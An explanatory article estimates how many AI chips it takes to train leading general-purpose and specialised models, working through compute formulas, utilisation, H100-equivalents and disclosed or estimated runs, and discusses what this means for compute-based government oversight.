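# How many chips it takes to train leading AI models in different fields, and what this means for oversight

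## Training compute, AI chips and why governments watch them

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips, and the number they need depends heavily on what the model is for. A model for one narrow task may need only a handful, while the largest models, which write, program and operate a computer, now need more than a hundred thousand. Governments now treat these chips as a way to influence AI. They restrict chip exports, pay for chips with public money and have at times required companies to report large-scale use.

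### How a neural network learns

Almost all of today's prominent AI models are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very large formula that turns one set of numbers into another. The input numbers might represent the brightness of each point in a photograph or the words in a sentence. The network transforms them through layers of small calculations to produce an answer. The answer depends on the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that set how strongly each calculation influences those in the next layer. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights.

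The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first answers are useless. Training improves the weights automatically. A program feeds the network a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with the next batch. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a text, so the right answer is the word the writer used. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what networks learn over billions or trillions of examples. In a network for images, the early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, although no programmer wrote a rule for either.

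Computers calculate each of those small adjustments by multiplying and adding. Training takes an enormous number of multiplications, most of which don't depend on one another. An accelerator, or AI chip, can therefore do thousands of them at once, whereas the main processor of an ordinary computer works through a few streams of varied instructions. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed to draw images on a screen. Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs, which let them train much bigger networks.

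### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. The two abbreviations look alike, and people often confuse them.

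Nvidia's H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI models, chips and data centres. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster than more precise ones. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation a second without sleeping, they would need nearly three days to match one second of an H100's work. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ operations (FLOP), which would take the same people around two billion years. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest for which it has a figure, though later models have probably passed it, since the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

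Dividing a model's training compute by the speed its chips sustain in practice gives the chip time required. A developer can supply that time by running many chips for a few weeks or fewer chips for longer. Because chips differ in speed by generation and maker, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. A hundred thousand newer chips can equal several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, so the number in a headline depends on which unit it uses.

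Figures for training compute are less certain than they look. Some developers publish theirs, and Epoch AI estimates others. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models, explains how reliable each estimate is. An estimate marked "confident" should be within a factor of three of the true value 90% of the time. For one marked "speculative", the factor is about 31. The database also counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for numerical precision. These uncertainties and conventions matter little when one model took a million times the compute of another, but they can matter a good deal when a model is close to a legal limit.

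### Training runs and everything around them

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model. It takes place on a cluster, a set of accelerators joined by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Developers have preferred to keep the chips close together because each works on part of the same calculation and they must constantly exchange results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019. A few years later, xAI's Colossus, in Tennessee, held 200,000. Limits on power and cooling are now pushing clusters of more than about 100,000 accelerators beyond a single data centre (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*), and makers of networking equipment are selling ways to link sites across regions.

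Large language models are trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge from a vast and varied body of text, images or other data. Bengio and colleagues write that this usually takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Most developers say little about their pretraining runs, but the open research project Marin publishes its logs as it works. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) at the start of September 2026, with pretraining due to finish on 1 December.

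The result is called a base model, and post-training then turns it into something useful. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples; a hospital group might use radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 improvements in general-purpose models have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the models are used.

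Post-training normally needs much less hardware than pretraining, though the amount varies. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips was enough to adjust all the weights of this model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had already pretrained. Anyone who can obtain a pretrained base model can therefore skip the stage that normally needs the most hardware.

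Before the run that produces a model, developers also train many smaller models to find out which design, data and settings work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who regards such experiments as essential before a long and costly pretraining run. Together they can use a lot of compute, though each may be modest. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, illustrates how much compute is available. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. By December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have completed 23 runs of that size every month.

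Inference is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the network calculates an answer without changing its weights. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training did, but popular services give billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already accounted for most AI compute. Reasoning models have increased the compute used for inference because they write out long intermediate steps before they reply.

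Large chip counts are easy to misread because they may cover a whole site or company rather than one training run. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centres puts Meta's Prometheus site at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site's owner can divide that capacity among one large training run, dozens of experiments and a chatbot's daily traffic. Company totals are broader still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* combines research, training and inference in its estimates for each of five leading developers. A single training run uses fewer chips than the site or company total, and the number is often harder to find out.

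### General-purpose and specialised models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many kinds of task. It fills in forms, edits spreadsheets, writes software, analyses scientific data and navigates programs built for human users. It is also a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, called it the company's largest training run and the first to use more than 100,000 chips for pretraining. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs and adds that 400,000 more are coming.

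A specialised model learns from one kind of data or does one kind of task. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules and cannot write letters or computer programs. Public discussion tends to overlook such models, but *AI's Never Just One Thing* points out that most definitions of AI cover far more than chatbots, including the many systems that read scanned documents or process speech and images.

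The boundary between general-purpose and specialised models is open to dispute, and AlphaFold 3 is a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt a model of molecular structure to various other problems, such as predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. That is a reasonable way to divide models by use, but it is less helpful for comparing chip counts, since it puts a model of molecules in the same class as one trained on a large part of the internet. Grouping models by the range of data and tasks they handle separates the two and places AlphaFold 3 among the specialised models.

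A developer can train some specialised models on a handful of AI chips, though leading ones for weather, protein structure or speech may take tens or hundreds. Leading general-purpose models take at least tens of thousands, and GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000. Even so, Sastry and colleagues observe that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities in some domains with far less compute than frontier systems use.

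### Chips as an object of policy

Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few firms can design and manufacture the advanced ones. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and computation it needs. Sastry and colleagues say governments could use it in three ways: to learn who is developing what, to steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules by cutting off hardware from those who break them. Governments already do some of this. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI, and advanced chipmaking equipment, to Chinese organisations, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls targeted data-centre chips and left out gaming chips, although Sastry and colleagues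 warned that consumer chips were becoming powerful enough to serve some of the same purposes. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have also put public money into computing facilities for AI, partly so that universities, which cannot match the spending of large companies, can train their own models.

The case for this kind of oversight rests on size, because a run that uses tens of thousands of chips for months is hard to hide and hard to carry out without the consent of whoever supplies the hardware, while a run on eight chips can take place in an ordinary office. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing outside any controls, to protect privacy and spare ordinary users. They also concede that some small, specialised models, such as those for military use, could be dangerous, and that policies aimed at compute will probably not be enough to deal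 with them. Training runs use anywhere from a handful of chips to over a hundred thousand. Which of them can a government see, and which could it stop?

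## How to turn training compute into a number of chips

Training compute alone does not fix how many chips a run occupies. The same 10²⁵ FLOP could come from a couple of hundred chips or from more than ten thousand, depending on which chips the developer has, how busy it keeps them and how long it is prepared to wait. A short formula connects these quantities:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

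The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs during the run. Peak FLOP/s is the speed a chip would reach if all its circuits were always in use, and utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. The last term is the length of the run in seconds, at 86,400 per day.

### Peak speed and utilisation

Analysts take the peak speed from the maker's datasheet, which is easy to misread. The H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. NVIDIA (2024) notes in a footnote to another edition that speeds are half as high without it. Training normally can't use the shortcut, so analysts should use the "dense" 16-bit speed, 989 trillion. The two are easy to confuse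 because 1,979 trillion is also the dense speed for 8-bit numbers. Anyone who copies it from the 16-bit line will get half the correct chip count. The H100 version that plugs into a standard PCIe slot is slower, with a dense 16-bit speed of about 756 trillion.

No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, mainly because chips calculate faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it has to perform almost 300 operations per byte to reach its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Some steps of training need far fewer. Chips in a cluster also lose time waiting for results from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the practical limit at about 75% of peak, even for a single chip. Among the large runs it lists, a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying hard to raise utilisation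 reached 43–52%, and Google reached 56.5% on one language model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs.

### A worked example

"Computer hardware requirements for cutting-edge AI systems vary significantly by domain", an undated chart that draws on Epoch AI's data, compares fields by assuming that every developer uses H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. An H100's dense 16-bit speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second, so over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) one chip delivers 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7,776,000, or about 2.6×10²¹ FLOP. Dividing a model's training compute by this figure gives the number of chips.

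| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days at 34% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 38 |
| 10²⁴ | 380 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,800 |
| 10²⁶ | 38,000 |

Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B provides a rough check on the formula. Training it took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, for which the formula gives about 14,500 H100s. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large models, lists 16,384. The two counts are close, but this doesn't confirm each assumption separately, since assuming a shorter run and higher utilisation would give a similar count.

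The chart's description of the H100 as the most powerful chip is out of date. By January 2026, a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia planned its next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026. It rates a site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 160 quintillion FLOP/s for 16-bit training, or 4,000 trillion per chip, which is four times the speed of an H100. Using Rubin chips would reduce the number needed in the last row of the table from 38,000 to about 9,500. Training with 8-bit numbers would reduce it to about 2,200, because Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

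Those two figures assume 34% utilisation, which is a safer assumption for the first than for the second. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin's memory speed as 22 trillion bytes a second, between six and seven times the H100's. That is a larger gain than the fourfold increase in arithmetic speed at 16 bits. At 8 bits, though, arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast, so the chip may spend more of its time waiting for data.

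### How far each assumption moves the answer

The next table takes the 10²⁵ row and changes the assumptions, first one at a time and then together.

| Assumptions for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 90 days, 34% utilisation | 3,800 |
| 30 days instead of 90 | 11,500 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 1,900 |
| 15% utilisation instead of 34% | 8,700 |
| 50% utilisation instead of 34% | 2,600 |
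| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 1,900 |
| Rubin instead of H100, 16-bit | 950 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 220 |
| Rubin, 8-bit, 180 days, 50% utilisation | 73 |

The last row is an optimistic case. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, and under this row's assumptions one rack could almost complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. Under the chart's assumptions, the same run needs 3,800 H100s.

Training time is the assumption a developer controls most directly. A developer willing to wait twice as long needs half as many chips. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute among the largest models since 2018 and found that the typical run became 1.53 times longer each year, while the number of chips grew 1.69-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. More chips explain about two-fifths of the growth in compute. At this pace, the length of a run doubles roughly every 20 months, which can't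 go on for long because a run of several years would produce an outdated model. Once runs stop getting longer, extra compute will have to come from more chips or faster ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the largest machines had been gaining equally from both, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year.

Utilisation depends on the hardware and on the stage of training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed only 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It based this on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed around American export controls, with the same peak speed but slower connections. For reinforcement learning it assumed even lower utilisation, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. These figures are rough, but a lower assumption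 is sound because the model has to write out many attempts at each task, and chips generate text much less efficiently than they process it in pretraining. At 10% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 13,000 H100s. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a formula that assumes 34% throughout will underestimate the number of chips.

Number format matters because a chip can process more numbers at once when each has fewer bits. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats in training. The actual saving is usually smaller than the table suggests, since developers tend to keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. FLOP totals are often published without the number format, which leaves the number of H100s needed uncertain by up to a factor of two.

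### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their dense 8-bit speeds. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, instead uses "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits, because halving the bits doubles the speed.

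For most chips, the choice of measure makes little difference, since nearly all of them follow that same pattern. Rubin is an exception. It equals 8.8 H100s by its 8-bit speed but only 4 by its 16-bit speed, so a cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips equals either 880,000 or 400,000 H100s. Multiplying by the number of bits doesn't remove the discrepancy. Comparing a Rubin cluster with an older one therefore requires knowing which format the conversion used and whether the developer trains in that format.

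All these conversions also use peak speeds. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore take different amounts of time to train the same model, depending on their memory, connections and software.

### Memory and networking

The formula counts only arithmetic, but in practice memory also sets a minimum number of chips. A chip can work only on numbers it can reach quickly, and a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A common method of training needs about 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for its latest correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the corrections. A model with 405 billion weights therefore needs about 6,500 gigabytes, or at least 81 H100s, not counting the memory for the intermediate results of each calculation.

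Suppose a developer already has such a model and wants to train it on another billion tokens. This takes about 2.4×10²¹ FLOP, so the formula gives one H100 for 90 days. But one H100 could not hold the model. The developer needs at least 81, which would finish the job in about a day. It could use fewer if it moved some of the numbers to the server's ordinary memory, which is much slower, or if it trained only a small set of added weights. Newer chips also lower the minimum. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 23 would be enough.

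Once a model is spread over many chips, the speed of the links between them matters too. H100s in the same server can exchange 900 billion bytes a second over Nvidia's own links, compared with 128 billion over a standard PCIe connection. Ordinary office or home internet is thousands of times slower still. A hundred H100s spread over ten offices would therefore train a model more slowly than a hundred in one cluster, but the formula treats them the same unless someone lowers the utilisation figure. Nvidia's Rubin racks link 72 chips closely enough for them to act as one accelerator. Nvidia claims that such a rack can train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation needed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* puts the gain in training speed per chip at 3.5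 times, so if the claim holds, a little of the saving must come from something other than the chips' raw speed.

Networking also limits how far a developer can shorten a run by adding chips. In theory, 344,000 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a day, but each chip would have so little to compute between data exchanges that most of them would spend much of the day waiting.

Small models largely avoid both problems. By the same calculation, a model with a billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and can fit on a single chip, which also tends to raise utilisation. For many specialised models, the formula therefore gives a chip count close to the real requirement, and fast links between chips matter much less.

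### Chips owned, research compute and cost

News reports often give the number of chips a company owns, which may have little to do with its training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Google owns a huge number of chips but divides them among Google DeepMind, its search and advertising systems, and outside customers. The number of chips a company uses is closer to the number it trains on, but still far too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and that roughly half its compute that year went to serving users and half to research and development.

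Final training runs take only a small part of that second half. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the runs behind released models with each company's total spending on research compute. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI's share was the same at the end of 2025, final runs used an average of about 84,000 of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, although a single run could use more than that for a few months.

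*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a model, including failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, whereas OpenAI's 9.6% implies about ten times. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Cottier and colleagues looked at the development of individual models and relied partly on evidence from GPT-3 and other older ones, while Denain and Wu included everything a company's researchers did. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of operations is likely to be higher than its share of spending.

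Cost is a poor guide to chip numbers because the same hardware can be priced in very different ways. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips and other equipment for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost $40 million. The smaller figure covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, because the owner could keep using it afterwards. Prices also change over time. Epoch AI found that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about two and a half times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. Even a rental bill gives only a rough estimate of compute. Denain and Wu allowed for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. With those prices and their range for utilisation in pretraining, the same bill could correspond to amounts of compute almost five times apart.

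### Estimating compute that developers do not publish

The formula needs a figure for training compute, and many developers don't release one. When they disclose the size of the model and of its training data, Epoch AI counts the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, because the program has to calculate both how each weight affected the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8×10²⁵, operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

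The rule needs adjusting for some designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights that each token passes through count. Many image networks apply the same few weights to every patch of a picture, so six operations per weight would be far too low an estimate. For these, Epoch AI counts connections instead of weights. If the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass counts separately.

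The other main method rearranges the chip formula to calculate compute, multiplying the number of chips by training time, peak speed and utilisation. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed 30% utilisation, that makes 8.1×10²¹ FLOP, which three H100s could now do in about 90 days. OpenAI did not give the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit because a large company would probably have used the faster option. For MedBERT, which trained on one V100 for a week, uncertainty about how the chip did its arithmetic could change the estimate fourfold. When Epoch AI could use both methods on the same model, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It prefers to count operations because that avoids guessing the utilisation.

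Some developers disclose neither. Epoch AI can then estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. To check this method, Epoch AI hid the known figures one at a time and estimated them from scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by much more. One estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5×10²⁵, which wrongly puts it above the 10²⁵ threshold in European law. The method is also unsuitable for reasoning models, because part of their score comes from extra computation when they answer.

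The reliability of a compute estimate depends on the source of its inputs. Epoch AI grades estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and Our World in Data gives examples of each. An estimate is "confident" if a technical paper reports, say, 30,000 H100s running for 45 days. It is "likely", meaning within a factor of ten, if it relies on a detailed leak or the size of a data centre, and "speculative" if it is a guess from models of similar ability. An error in the compute estimate causes a proportional error in the chip count. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 8.2×10²⁴ and 4.4×10²⁵. On the chart's assumptions, that range corresponds to 3,100 to 16,800 H100s.

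Regulators can ask developers for more accurate estimates. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for its AI Act describe the same two main methods, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A company with its own training logs should meet that requirement easily, while outsiders' "confident" estimates can still be wrong by a factor of three.

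## What leading general-purpose models require

Developers rarely publish a training run's compute, chip count and duration together, so any comparison of leading models mixes disclosed figures with estimates. The last column of this table shows how many H100s would be needed to supply each model's training compute in 90 days at 34% utilisation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips used | H100s for 90 days |
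|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1×10²⁵, estimate | Undisclosed | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8×10²⁵, disclosed | 16,384 H100s, disclosed | 14,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3.3×10²⁴, calculated from disclosed inputs | 2,048 H800s, disclosed | 1,300 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5×10²⁶, estimate | Some or all of a 200,000-chip cluster | 190,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Undisclosed | More than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, disclosed | Unknown |

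### Two well-documented runs

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B reports 30.84 million H100-hours of training, equivalent to 16,384 chips running without interruption for about 78 days. Dividing the model's training compute by this chip time gives a utilisation of about 35%, close to the 34% assumption.

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and took less than a tenth as much compute. DeepSeek's technical report (2024) says that pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The model has 671 billion weights, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, compared with all 405 billion in Llama. That accounts for most of the difference in compute, since the two models trained on similar amounts of text. Utilisation was again about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers,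 and utilisation was only 17% of the 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek estimated that training the model, including post-training, cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Its report says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, though many readers took it for the full cost of developing the model.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed within months, at an estimated total of about 5×10²⁶. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. At 34% utilisation, the whole cluster would have needed 86 days to perform 5×10²⁶ operations, so the estimate is at least physically plausible.

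Grok 4's large training compute did not give it a clear lead. Transformer reports that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods.

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 broke this pattern and took less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier the same year. Epoch AI expected growth to resume with GPT-6 because OpenAI's supply of chips was growing faster than its training runs. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run.

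OpenAI has given the approximate number of chips used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra but not the run's length or total compute, so its compute can only be estimated as a range. Epoch AI counts a GB200, one of the Grace Blackwell chips, as 2.53 H100s. At 34% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 GB200s would perform about 2.2×10²⁶ operations in 30 days, 6.6×10²⁶ in 90 days and 1.3×10²⁷ in 180 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could as much as double these totals. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have used less compute than Grok 4 or several times as much.

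### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes this last point to a follow-up message from McCandlish.

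McCandlish's explanation was that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms as well as added compute. He said progress could speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that it can't see their data. This claim is hard to check, and it makes the company look good. But he used the disclosure to argue for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and he accepted that the company would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the information.

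The disclosure gives an upper limit for most of the models but no totals for individual ones. It also omits the number and type of chips, the length of the runs and the number format. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. Loss measures how well a base model predicts text, so it doesn't show how many chips were used in pretraining.

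"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. Nesov had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but cut this to 25,000 after the disclosure. These are one outsider's guesses, but such a large revision shows how weak the public evidence had been.

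Earlier evidence suggested the same. In a 2025 note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If the cost was $30 million and an H100 rented for $2 an hour, it would have covered renting about 7,000 H100s for 90 days. At 34% utilisation, they would have performed about 1.8×10²⁵ operations, less than half the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

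### Is 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ typical?

Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the training compute of leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. He was arguing that a proposed legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was too low, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure is at least ten times what McCandlish gave for most of the year's Claude models.

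Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s, 15,000 GB200s or 9,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, assuming 34% utilisation and 16-bit numbers. Training with 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time takes ten times as many chips.

Both men could be right, because Sacks was describing the leading models, while McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases. Still, 10²⁷ is twice the largest total Epoch AI has estimated. GPT-6 Astra would have reached 10²⁷ if 100,000 GB200s had run for about 136 days, or as few as 68 days with 8-bit numbers. So Sacks's figure is believable for the largest runs of 2026, but it is a poor guide to how much compute a highly capable model needs.

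The disclosure also casts doubt on forecasts based on past growth. Epoch AI extended earlier trends to project about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If other developers have improved their methods as much as Anthropic says it has, the actual number could be well below that.

The figure of 38,000 H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP could be too low for a model that had a lot of reinforcement learning, which keeps chips less busy. If half the operations went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half into pretraining at 34%, the run would need the equivalent of 84,000 H100s for 90 days. McCandlish's limit on operations therefore limits the number of chips less tightly.

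### How the clusters have grown

The most detailed public record of the machines behind these runs is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They gathered data on 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, web searches and an existing list to which owners voluntarily submit their supercomputers. Each system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI training and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

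The researchers estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they found about half of the systems that matter most here, those behind the 25 largest training runs they knew of. Google's machines are a notable gap because the company says little about where it installs its TPUs. The growth rates come from 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up. If the researchers missed some large early machines, true growth was slower than they found.

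The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at a United States government laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had about seven times as many chips, each about eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so it was more than 50 times as powerful overall.

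AI chips in general improved more slowly, at about 1.4-fold a year for 16-bit arithmetic. The leading machines improved faster because their owners bought the newest chips. Their hardware costs and power needs roughly doubled each year. Colossus cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, faster than the machines did, partly because companies overtook governments and universities. The performance of companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold in the public sector, and companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Longer training runs explain much of the remaining difference. The length of the largest runs increased 1.5-fold a year, which, multiplied by the 2.7-fold growth in performance, gives about fourfold growth in compute a year.

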